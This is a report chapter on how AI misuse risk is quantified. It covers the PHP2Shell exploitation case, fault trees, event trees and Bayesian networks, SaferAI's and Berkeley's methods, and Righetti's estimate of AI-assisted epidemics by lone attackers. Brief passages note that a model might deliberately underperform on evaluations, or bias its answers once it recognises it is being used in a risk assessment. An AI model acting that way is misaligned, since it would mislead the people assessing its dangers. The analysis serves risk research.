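*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first detected attempts took place on October 17, four days before the patches, and that mass activity began shortly after the release. By October 22, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had yet worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). A day later, *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) linked some attempts to the operators of an existing botnet, a network of hijacked devices.

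The botnet operators were already criminals, and they started using a new method within days after it became public. This fits the view that attackers choose methods partly by opportunity. It is weaker evidence that better AI models increase the number of attackers, because the immediate trigger was the news about PHP, and nobody knows how many people were behind the millions of attempts.

Reports of successful attacks emerged more slowly. The US cybersecurity agency confirmed on October 26 that attackers had exploited the flaws. The next day, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that the extent of the successful attacks was still unclear and that the feared mass exploitation had apparently not happened. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a break-in at a European government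 body. The intruders reached password data, and there were signs that they had used AI agents.

*Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported on October 29 that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, had found 24 compromised firewalls in what it suspected was a Chinese campaign. Two of them appeared to belong to an environment affiliated with the US government. The attackers had selected about 240 targets from an initial 19,000, so they got into roughly one in ten of those they chose. Almost none of the attempts that Cloudflare counted seem to have worked, so a single success rate for "PHP attacks" would not describe either set of attacks well.

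Dream also found traces of several AI tools, including Anthropic's coding assistant and models from two Chinese companies. The attackers therefore probably used AI, but the traces don't show how much it helped them.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, had expected a wave of mass attacks and attributes the limited damage to the months PHP's maintainers spent quietly helping large hosting companies prepare. The flaws were also hard to exploit, which Whittaker regards as luck. In the risk equation, the number of attempts was enormous, but the probability of success was very low. Many people who feared the worst probably assumed that a flaw AI could help find would also be easy to exploit.

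The small number of known victims may also be misleading. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the intruders had only installed a way to return later, so some of the harm may not have happened yet. On October 22, officials were still saying that no attack had worked. Most of the break-ins that Dream found took place over the next two days and did not become public until a week after the statement.

In late November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened PHP2Shell's route of attack. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or an overreaction. Even when analysts can count millions of attempts, they may have to wait months to learn how many succeeded.

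## Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

To turn estimates of skill, access, detection and intent into an estimate of risk, an analyst has to work out which events must all happen, which are alternatives, and which become more likely once something else has happened. Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks are three ways to represent these relationships. Engineers developed the first two for machines, and the best-known examples come from nuclear reactors.

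### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from one bad outcome, which engineers call the top event, and works back to its causes. The *Reactor Safety Study* illustrated the method with a loss of electric power to a reactor's safety systems. These systems need alternating current for power and direct current for control, so losing either disables them. But the plant loses alternating current only if both the outside grid and its own generators fail.

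Causes combine at gates. At an AND gate every cause has to occur, and at an OR gate any one of them is enough. If two causes A and B are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely, then:

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B)

Without the subtraction, cases in which both occur would be counted twice. As an invented example, suppose that in some emergency the grid fails with probability 0.1, the generators with probability 0.05 and the direct current with probability 0.01. The probability of losing alternating current is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. The probability of losing at least one kind of current is 0.005 + 0.01 − 0.00005, or about 0.015.

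A cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if every failure in it is needed. This tree has two minimal cut sets. One is the loss of direct current alone, and the other is the loss of both the grid and the generators. Listing them shows where a repair would help. If the generators never failed, the probability of the top event would fall only from about 1.5% to 1%, because a loss of direct current would still disable everything.

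In a misuse model, the top event is a successful attack, and the causes are things that go right for the attacker. Murray and colleagues break attacks down in much this way, and their main difficulty is knowing when to stop. They split each step until an expert can estimate each part and the parts cover all the ways AI might help. They leave out steps that are useful to an attacker but unnecessary, and steps whose failure an earlier step already covers.

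Splitting a step into smaller ones makes it easier to match each to a benchmark, since most benchmarks test narrow skills. But whoever splits the step has to list the routes through it, and will miss some. An expert who instead estimates how often a skilled group gets past the barrier by any route can draw on general experience of such groups, including routes that nobody has listed. Some models add a small probability, called a leak term, for routes left out of the tree. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, which treats every unlisted route as impossible and lowers their estimates.

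### Event trees and the product rule

An event tree works forward from a first event to its possible endings. In the *Reactor Safety Study*'s simplified example, a large pipe breaks. The analyst asks whether the plant has electric power, whether the emergency cooling works, whether the systems that remove radioactive material work, and whether the containment building holds. Four yes-or-no questions allow 16 sequences, but some are impossible. For instance, the cooling can't work without power, so the analyst can remove every branch in which the power is out and the cooling works.

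The probability of a whole sequence is a product in which each term takes the earlier events as given. For a sequence s made up of events s_1, s_2 and so on:

P(s) = ∏ P(s_i | s_1, …, s_{i−1})

The symbol ∏ means "multiply these together", and the vertical bar means "given". With three events, the formula is P(s_1) × P(s_2 | s_1) × P(s_3 | s_1, s_2).

This rule holds whether or not the events affect one another. Errors come from leaving out the condition, which is written after the bar. Suppose the power fails one time in 100, and the cooling fails one time in 100 when the power is on and always when it is off. The plant then loses both one time in 100. Multiplying the two one-in-100 figures would give one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too low.

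### When the steps are not independent

Wrongly assuming independence can make a total too low or too high. If an attack needs several steps and the same people tend to succeed at all of them, multiplying the average success rates underestimates how often the attack succeeds. For the mixed group of bicycle thieves, multiplying the averages predicted 25 thefts instead of 34.

For alternative routes, assuming independence has the opposite effect and overstates the attacker's chance of success. If two routes each work half the time, the chance that at least one works is 75% if they are independent, but only 50% if the attacker's skill makes them always work or fail together.

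Murray and colleagues ask experts for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded, which is what the product rule requires. The answers are only as good as the experts' ability to imagine attackers who have already completed those earlier steps, rather than average attackers.

The analyst's uncertainty about a model can also make the steps of an attack dependent. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be very helpful or nearly useless to attackers. If it is very helpful, each of five steps succeeds 80% of the time, and if it is nearly useless, each succeeds 20% of the time. The attacker uses the same model throughout, so the probability that all five steps succeed is the average of 0.8⁵ and 0.2⁵, or about 16%. Treating the steps as independent, each with the average success rate of 50%, would give only about 3%, less than a fifth of the correct figure.

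Jackson and colleagues warn in a September 2026 workshop paper that this is probably common, because a model that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others. Most current risk models assume independence anyway, partly because modeling dependence takes a lot of work. Five factors form ten pairs that might be related, and ten factors form 45.

Murray and colleagues address part of the problem in their Monte Carlo simulation by taking all the values in each run from a single expert, so the estimates of someone who is pessimistic about everything stay together. This preserves the disagreement between experts, but it doesn't account for the possibility that one expert's estimates are too high or too low on every step. A copula, a function that links uncertain quantities without changing the range of any of them, could represent that possibility, but Murray and colleagues left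 copulas out of their models for simplicity.

Evaluation mistakes can also affect many factors at once. If evaluators don't draw out everything a model can do, or if the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), every estimate that relies on the test results will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other single factor in a risk model that included it explicitly.

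### Bayesian networks

Ordinary trees are not well suited to shared causes like these. A Bayesian network handles them more easily. It is a graph in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows a direct influence. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its possible states for every combination of its parents' states. The product rule then becomes:

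P(x_1, …, x_n) = ∏ P(x_i | parents of x_i)

Each term now depends only on direct influences instead of everything that came earlier, so the analyst has far fewer probabilities to estimate.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who formalized Bayesian networks, used the example of a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. In a common textbook version, the chance of a burglary is 0.001 and that of an earthquake is 0.002. The alarm rings 94% of the time if there is only a burglary, 29% if there is only an earthquake, and 0.1% if there is neither. Taking all cases together, the chance that it rings is about 0.00252.

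When the alarm does ring, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a burglary:

P(burglary | alarm) = P(alarm | burglary) × P(burglary) / P(alarm) ≈ 0.94 × 0.001 / 0.00252 ≈ 0.37

If the owner then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, the probability of a burglary drops to about 0.003, because the earthquake is enough to explain the alarm. If the owner had not known whether the alarm had rung, the radio report would have left the probability of a burglary at 0.001. Whether evidence about one node changes the estimate for another therefore depends on the arrows and on what else the analyst knows.

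### Where a benchmark score enters the network

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, sketches a network for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get people to reveal information or open something harmful. One node represents how well AI writes, another represents an organization's email filters, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

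Suppose a new model scores high on a writing benchmark. An analyst enters the score as evidence about how well AI writes, and the calculation carries the change along the arrows, raising the probability that the employee opens the email. The estimate for the filters does not change if no chain of arrows leads to them from AI's writing and nobody has yet observed whether the employee opened the email.

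A Bayesian network makes the division between model-dependent and model-independent factors easy to see. The factors a reader can reach by following the arrows from the model's capabilities are model-dependent in that network, and the rest are model-independent.

Leaving out an arrow assumes that one factor has no direct effect on another, which may be wrong. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If organizations start using such models to filter their email, the network also needs an arrow from AI capability to the filters. A more capable model would then help both the attacker and the defender, and could make the final outcome better or worse.

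In Murray and colleagues' method, a factor with no estimate of uplift is the equivalent of a missing arrow. They skip these estimates when something other than the model limits how often attacks begin, or when a step already succeeds more than 85% of the time without AI. Skipping the easy steps saves the experts time and matters little for any one step, since a probability of 0.85 can rise by at most 18%. But if a model raised the probability of three such steps from 0.85 to 1, the overall chance of success would rise by 63%. Some factors may therefore look model-independent only because their uplift was left unestimated to save time.

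### Supplying the missing numbers

Murray and colleagues get most of their numbers from a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates over several rounds and see how the others answered. Their version, called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), has two rounds of answers with a discussion in between. People with a record of accurate forecasting join the discussion to question the experts' reasoning. The experts don't have to agree or change their minds.

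For each estimate, the expert gives four answers: the low and high ends of a range, a best guess, and their confidence in the range. Asking for all four helps guard against overconfidence.

The experts repeat this for about five levels of AI capability, each represented by a benchmark task. For each level, they imagine a model that solves that task and all the easier ones more than nine times out of ten, but usually fails at anything harder. The analysts can then draw a curve through the answers and read off an estimate for a model that falls between two levels. The method depends on ranking the tasks by difficulty. A real model may solve a hard task and fail an easier one, and then it has no clear place on the curve.

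The next step is to turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the beta distribution, which always stays between zero and one and can lean toward either end. For quantities such as costs, they use a related distribution called PERT, whose mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum. If a repair most likely takes five days but could take anywhere from two to 20, the mean is seven days. Using only the most likely value would underestimate the average. Murray and colleagues don't treat an expert's lowest and highest values as absolute limits. They choose a and b so that the distribution matches the expert's stated confidence.

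These distributions describe how unsure the expert is about the average, not how much attacks differ from one another. An expert might be fairly sure that the average loss is $1 million even though a few attacks cost $100 million. The method can therefore miss the effect of rare, enormous losses.

Where some real data exist, analysts can combine them with expert opinion. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of past cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert estimates a probability of 20% and the analyst gives this estimate the weight of ten cases, equivalent to two successes in ten. If real records then show 40 successes in 100 cases, the combined estimate is 42 out of 110, or 38%. If they show only two successes in five, which is the same rate, the combined estimate is four out of 15, or 27%. The weight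 given to the expert therefore matters most when data are scarce, as they usually are for severe misuse.

The expert review of Murray and colleagues' baseline estimates is also less conclusive than it may sound. The cybersecurity expert objected to all three falsified probabilities, but had been told that some of the numbers might be false. Two of the objections were mild. For one, Murray and colleagues had raised the most likely value from 50% to 85%, and the expert called the estimate "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. The expert's judgment was closer to the original figure in all three cases, but a reviewer who had not been warned might have accepted a number like 85%.

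Because suitable experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also used a language model to make estimates. They gave it five invented profiles of cybersecurity specialists and averaged the answers. Switching between two benchmarks that test similar skills as the basis for its answers changed the resulting estimates of uplift by at most 3.6 percentage points. The simulated experts were therefore consistent, but they could still be wrong. Their answers followed the same trend as those of one of two groups of human experts, but it is unclear which group was right.

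Workshop participants saw simulated experts as a possible answer to the shortage, but some doubted their accuracy. Jackson and colleagues also point out in the workshop paper that the method is circular, because it uses AI to judge the danger of AI. A more advanced model might recognize that it was taking part in a risk assessment and give biased answers. Policymakers may also be less willing to act on a simulated expert's opinion, even if its forecasts are as good as a person's.

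### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organization that focuses on managing AI risks, use a six-step method. They choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the baseline, select risk indicators such as benchmarks, ask experts how each factor would change with the indicators, and combine the results. They use all three formalisms together by arranging the factors in a Bayesian network that contains small fault trees and event trees.

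The method produces a distribution of yearly harm for each scenario. A decision-maker could use it to support a claim such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion". Because the method estimates each step separately, it can also show which steps contribute most to the increase. SaferAI has applied it to cyberattacks but not yet in depth to other risks.

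Each factor in the method relies on a single benchmark. Murray and colleagues look for one that researchers take seriously, that is relevant to the step, and that the best models are not close to solving. Using two benchmarks for the same factor would give a fuller picture, but the experts would have to consider every combination of levels. With five levels on each benchmark, they would have to make 25 estimates instead of five.

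Such a detailed method can cover only a few scenarios. Murray and colleagues admit that they gave up breadth so that experts could make their estimates with some confidence, and that their method doesn't produce a figure for total risk.

Organizers could instead show experts everything known about a new model and ask them directly how much damage it will cause. The experts could then allow for things that the network leaves out, such as defenders spending more on security once losses rise. But two experts might give the same total while imagining completely different attacks, and nobody would know which part of the estimate to check. Asking for both kinds of estimate would at least show when experts agree on every step but not on the total. Such a disagreement is probably about how the steps fit together, which the organizers decided before anyone answered a question.

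### Berkeley's networks for thresholds

SaferAI starts with an attack and estimates how much harm it would cause. Under the Berkeley proposal, analysts first define a threshold for what would be intolerable, then assess how close the world is to crossing it. Jackson and colleagues want to replace vague wording such as "meaningful" assistance with probabilities that analysts can update. The final node of a network might have four states, "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", each with its own probability.

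With such a network, analysts could assume that the threshold has been crossed and work backward to the most likely causes, as the owner of the burglar alarm does. They could also change one input at a time to see which capability would be most dangerous if it improved unexpectedly, or which defense would reduce the risk most.

Jackson and colleagues begin the phishing case with a sample threshold, which is met if AI changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope or dramatically shifts the threat. They narrow this to phishing and group AI's possible effects into more convincing messages, better choice of targets, more automation and more attacks. They then list evidence that could help assess each group of effects and the defenses against it.

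Some of this evidence is much easier to use than the rest. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in phishing messages from a fully automated AI system, about the same as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary ones. An analyst could use these figures fairly directly in a node for how persuasive the messages are. An industry group counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. That count doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, so it is weak evidence of how much of the increase AI caused.

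Jackson and colleagues present the phishing network as an illustration and don't calculate a risk from it. They acknowledge that there is no standard method for converting evaluation results into probabilities. This conversion is the most important step in using benchmark scores, and SaferAI's expert elicitation is one attempt at it.

Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation, partly because they think simulations usually need a good historical record. But SaferAI runs its simulations inside a Bayesian network, using experts' estimates. A Bayesian network can also produce a precise-looking answer from very little data, and that answer mostly reflects the opinions that went into it. Jackson and colleagues accept that there may not be enough data for a complex network. They add that society has to decide how much risk is intolerable, because this can't be settled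 with statistics.

### Bands instead of exact probabilities

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses less precise estimates. An assessor chooses one broad band for a harm's likelihood and another for its severity, and a table combines the two into one of ten risk levels. Touzet and colleagues call this kind of approach semi-quantitative. Their example is Britain's National Risk Register, which compares threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact.

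As Murray and colleagues report, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest estimating likelihood with this formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The second and third terms may depend on the model, as the first does. A more capable model may attract more misuse, which raises the second term, and may make misuse more effective, which raises the third. The formula is easy to apply because it has only three terms, but each can mix effects that a longer breakdown would separate.

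Probability bands are useful when an expert can't choose between 2% and 5% but is confident that the answer lies between 1% and 10%. They are less useful for measuring uplift. A model that raises the probability of a harm from 1.5% to 9% makes it six times as likely, but the estimate stays in the 1% to 10% band. A rise from 9% to 11% moves the estimate into a different band. Multiplying bands also widens them quickly. The product of two probabilities between 1% and 10% lies between 0.01% and 1%, so the highest possible value is 100 times the lowest.

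The main strength of this proposal is its search for hazards. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access or affect, and the parts of society it might harm, rather than starting with familiar attacks. They trace possible pathways forward from the system and backward from the harm, and they consider dangers from incompetence as well as competence. This should find scenarios that SaferAI would miss because it favors attacks with a historical record. Murray and colleagues object that the search may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Assessors could combine the two approaches, using the broad search and rough bands to choose which scenarios deserve months of expert attention.

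### Objections from the workshop

Reactor engineers have a list of parts and can ask how each might fail. General-purpose AI has no such list, because people can use it in places and for purposes its developers never considered. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues treat this as a basic difference between AI and the industries that developed these methods. A systematic search such as the one Wisakanto and colleagues propose reduces the problem, but nobody can know how many pathways it has missed.

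If a risk model covers only some of the possible scenarios, its total may be too low, so participants suggested reading many current estimates as lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is low enough. This reading also assumes that the estimates for the included scenarios aren't exaggerated.

Adding scenarios and detail soon becomes impractical. A node with ten parents, each with two possible states, needs a table with 1,024 rows. In SaferAI's method, a model with 20 factors and five levels of capability would need 100 estimates from each expert, with four answers each, and the experts would repeat them all in the second round. A larger network can look more accurate even though it depends on more guesses. Many participants doubted that the available data could justify so much detail.

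One option is to build several small models, since a model for finding the best defense doesn't need the same structure as one for deciding whether a threshold has been crossed. If models with different assumptions all rank one safeguard above another, that ranking is useful even if their estimates of total damage differ. Groups could also share parts of their models. Cybersecurity researchers already have a common catalog of attackers' methods, but no equivalent exists for biological risks.

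The workshop paper compares this approach to weather forecasting, where meteorologists combine several models and give more weight to those with a better record. Meteorologists can check their forecasts every day, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so analysts would have to choose the weights by judgment. Several models that rely on the same experts and benchmarks may also give similar results because they share a mistake.

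Most current risk models describe a single moment, while attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. A Bayesian network can't contain a loop, so it can't directly show attacks leading to better defenses that then change the attacks. Analysts can add separate nodes for each period, but this multiplies the number of estimates they need. They could instead keep the network simple and revise it often. Participants favored revising it when something important happens, such as the release of a much more capable model, rather than only on fixed dates, but they doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up.

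The most serious objection is that nobody can check the totals. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the catastrophes in these models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Participants did not resolve this problem, but they suggested testing whether a model's conclusions change when uncertain inputs change, and keeping a list of its assumptions with the evidence for each. These checks can show that a model is fragile or out of date, but a model that passes them can still be wrong.

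Testing individual parts of a model is more promising. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before uplift trials and then compare them with the results. Such a comparison was informative for the Active Site laboratory trial, where far fewer people finished the core tasks than specialists and forecasters had expected. A risk model that used their forecasts would have had too high a baseline and would have included a more than twofold increase in the success rate from AI, which the trial did not find.

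## A published estimate for biological attacks by individuals

Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI policy, is the fullest public attempt to quantify every factor in one misuse pathway. In its scenario, one to five people deliberately start an epidemic without direction from a state or terrorist organization. An epidemic here means a contagious disease outbreak that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years.

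Righetti chose epidemics because they could kill far more people than most other attacks. Individuals are the attackers least able to succeed today, so AI could raise their chances the most. The report leaves out states, larger groups and other kinds of weapon, so its totals are better read as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

### Six factors and three groups

The calculation is a longer version of the risk equation:

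expected deaths a year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of escalation × deaths per epidemic

Laboratory success is the chance that a person could make a known virus in a working laboratory without interference. Operational success covers the practical obstacles outside the laboratory. The attempt rate, which Righetti calls the radicalization rate, is the share of people who would put at least a month of effort into an attack in a given year. Escalation means that a released virus causes an epidemic.

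The first four factors differ between people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and everyone else with enough money to try. These are the central values for the baseline, without help from advanced AI:

| Factor | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
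| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chance of escalation | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The evidence for these values is uneven. For the number of people, Righetti starts with American degree records, adjusts for outdated skills and for people who couldn't afford the equipment, and scales the result up to the world. Righetti takes the average death toll from the history of natural epidemics. There is plenty of data on these, but the average depends heavily on a few extreme events. Most of the historical estimates imply an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, and leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million lowers this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

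Laboratory success was harder to estimate because Righetti knew of no public study of how well beginners do in a laboratory. Some of the experts interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their specialty. Others thought most beginners could succeed with online resources and courses.

The estimate depends heavily on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that of people willing to spend one month on an attack, 32% would continue for three months, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. These figures are based on past plots and a survey, with studies of dieting and gym membership as a rough check. On these assumptions, people who would spend at least a year account for 63% of the successes among science graduates. But a model that helped only the most persistent people would not help most potential attackers. To raise the average success rate by much,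 it would have to enable beginners to succeed within three to six months, before most of them gave up.

The 20% chance of escalation has the weakest public evidence behind it. Righetti based it largely on private conversations with experts and gave few details because the subject is sensitive, so outsiders can't check it the way they can check the number of graduates.

### Multiplying the central values

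Of the 150,000 people with biology doctorates, 20% could do the laboratory work and 67% of those would also succeed operationally, which leaves about 20,000 people. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, they would carry out about 0.006 attacks a year. The same calculation gives about 0.0016 attacks a year for science graduates and 0.0005 for others. The total is 0.0081 attacks a year, or slightly less than one a century. Since one attack in five escalates, the chance of an epidemic is about 0.16% a year.

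Righetti's published estimate is 0.15% a year, or one such epidemic about every 670 years. It comes from a Monte Carlo simulation with 100,000 runs, so the two figures needn't match exactly.

Fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted have a biology doctorate, but this group accounts for about three quarters of the expected attacks. The baseline is therefore mostly an estimate of what a small number of trained people might do.

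In the summary tables, Righetti labels the operational row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the section on this factor gives about the same figures as success rates. In that section, 22,000 of the 33,000 people with doctorates who succeed in the laboratory also succeed operationally. That is two thirds, so the 67% must be a success rate. Misreading the figures as failure rates would be hard to notice from the total, which becomes 0.18% a year instead of 0.16%, because the resulting lower success rate for people with doctorates nearly offsets the higher rates for everybody else.

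Some other values vary within the report. Operational success for the two less trained groups is 26% in some tables and 33% in another, while the text mentions an upward adjustment to 50%. Laboratory success for others is either 0.1% or 0.05%. With any of these values, the product stays between 0.16% and 0.2%, again because people with doctorates account for most of it.

The death toll is a worse match. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year, but the published figure is 2,000. This is probably because 2,000 is the simulation's median result, whereas 2.5 million is an average raised by a few enormous epidemics. If so, the published figure understates expected deaths in the strict sense, which would give those rare epidemics their full weight.

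### A model that coaches beginners

In Righetti's main scenario, AI passes two tests. The first is a trial in which 100 science graduates have three months to complete the laboratory work, and AI raises the share who succeed by ten percentage points. The control group has the internet and AI models roughly as good as the best of 2023, so the trial would measure nearly all the uplift since then, not just what the newest model adds. In the second test, science graduates use AI to write attack plans, and a panel of judges scores the plans 7 out of 9 on average, or "satisfactory". Teams with only the internet scored about 3.5 in RAND's earlier exercise.

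If AI passed both tests and nobody added safeguards, these factors would change:

| Factor | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success | 20% to 40% | 1% to 11% | 0.1% to 1% |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 (no change) | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

The number of people able to carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%. The published estimate of annual deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, using a US government figure for the value of preventing a death.

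The number of capable people rises about elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that rarely attempt an attack. Even after their attempt rate doubles, science graduates are only a fifth as likely to try as people with doctorates. The laboratory success rate of people with doctorates, meanwhile, only doubles. Under the central values, science graduates now account for about 60% of expected attacks, up from about 20% in the baseline.

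Only the rise from 1% to 11% follows directly from the imagined trial. Righetti adds the other changes by judgment. A model that can coach science graduates would probably help people with doctorates too, and better odds may prompt more attempts. The assumed doubling of the attempt rate in the two less trained groups accounts for about 40% of the scenario's total risk, but no laboratory trial could show whether it would happen.

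The estimate leaves operational success unchanged, even though one of the two tests is about operational planning, because Righetti assumes that two effects roughly cancel. Better plans would help people get past the practical obstacles, but the people who reach that stage would be less capable on average. Both effects are plausible, but neither has been measured, and it would be a coincidence if they were equal. The operational factor looks model-independent in the table only because of this assumption.

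### A more dangerous virus

In a second scenario, AI also helps people find a virus that is deadlier and more likely to spread. In Sandbrink's terms, this raises the ceiling of harm instead of widening access. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, but the chance of escalation rises from 20% to 30%, and average deaths per epidemic rise from 2.5 million to 10 million.

The yearly chance of an epidemic increases only from 1.05% to 1.3%, while the published death toll increases from 14,000 a year to 52,000. The chance of an epidemic rises by less than half, even though the central value for the chance of escalation rises by half, because the simulation uses ranges. The top of the range for escalation rises from 40% to 60%, but the bottom stays at 10%, so the middle rises proportionally less than the central value.

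The probability of an epidemic is similar in the two scenarios. They differ almost entirely in the number of deaths per epidemic, which a trial with beginners would not measure.

### Changing one factor at a time

Righetti also changed one factor at a time, holding the rest at baseline. If the laboratory success rate among science graduates rises to 10%, about ten times the baseline, the estimated yearly death toll stays below 10,000. If their attempt rate rises to one per million, more than 30 times the baseline, the toll stays below 33,000. If both rates rise to these levels, the toll exceeds 100,000.

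The two factors multiply within the same group, so AI could pose a significant risk even if neither factor has an alarming effect when tested separately.

### How uncertain the totals are

The 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% a year for the baseline and 0.15% to 12.75% for the coaching scenario. In deaths, the range is 146 to 35,000 for the baseline and about 1,200 to 305,000 for the coaching scenario. The main sources of uncertainty in the baseline are the attempt rate among people with biology doctorates and the small chance of an extremely deadly epidemic.

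The top of the baseline range is higher than the central estimate for the scenario, but this doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. If far more people want to attack than Righetti assumes, for example, both figures are too low by a similar factor. The sevenfold increase is therefore less uncertain than either total, but the absolute increase is at least as uncertain as the baseline.

### Eleven reviewers

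Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed a draft in March and April 2025. Righetti looked for specialists with differing published views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. Each reviewer spent around five hours entering their own values into the risk model and could then give a different final answer if they didn't trust the result. They could also revise their estimates after seeing a summary of what the others had said.

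| Yearly chance of an epidemic | Baseline | Coaching scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Median of all 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Median of the six specialists | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The totals are similar, but the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and estimates first, which probably drew their answers closer to his. The reviewers also disagreed more than the medians show, since some gave ranges for the same factor that didn't overlap.

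The specialists agreed with Righetti more about the baseline than about the effect of AI. Their median estimate of the number of capable people rose from 75,000 to 350,000, an increase less than half as steep as the report's. Their median estimate of the death toll rose from 5,000 a year to 7,000, while Righetti's rose sevenfold. These ratios are rough, because the medians before and after may come from different people, but they suggest that the specialists expected AI coaching to have a smaller effect than Righetti did.

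The written comments help explain why. One reviewer considered raising the attempt rate in the coaching scenario but decided that this was "too speculative", and two others made similar comments. Another reviewer could not see AI solving the technical problems for a lone attacker. Several doubted that operational success was a useful factor, and one pointed out that a person who is good at the science may be terrible at staying undetected. Reviewers also disagreed about whether a technical education makes people more or less likely to turn to violence. This matters because the baseline assumes that people with biology doctorates are ten times as likely to attempt an attack as science graduates.

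### A larger survey of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a larger survey from 2025, in which 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. This death toll is ten times the one in Righetti's definition, but the question also covers laboratory accidents and attackers of every kind. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

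The experts then gave estimates for various levels of AI ability. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most respondents did not expect a model to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

Taken literally, those answers imply that the risk was already five times the baseline. But when the Forecasting Research Institute later put a similar question to a panel of 77 superforecasters and specialists, the median was again 0.3%. Perhaps many of them had not heard about o3's result, or perhaps the test score seemed less alarming once a model had achieved it and little else had changed. Either way, forecasters who say the risk will be 1.5% if a model passes a test may not give that estimate once a model has passed it.

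The survey also covered safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to do the laboratory work. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept the weights of their most advanced models private and protected the models against attempts to get around their safeguards, and major economies required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the increase over the baseline. They would change the conditions of access and the practical obstacles an attacker faces, without making the models less capable.

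The 0.4% is an expert judgment about measures that work across the major economies, not a measurement of existing ones. The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes the combined effect of the two measures, so the figure doesn't show how much either would achieve alone.

Righetti compares the coaching scenario with the survey question that seemed closest to it, for which the estimates rose from 0.3% to about 2%. The increase is similar, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Righetti had used other answers from the same survey to help set the values for persistence and laboratory success. The 2% estimate also fits poorly with the 1.25% for a case in which AI helps half of non-experts, since a larger gain in skill should not produce a smaller risk. The two figures probably reflect different questions or different groups of respondents.

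### What later trials have overtaken

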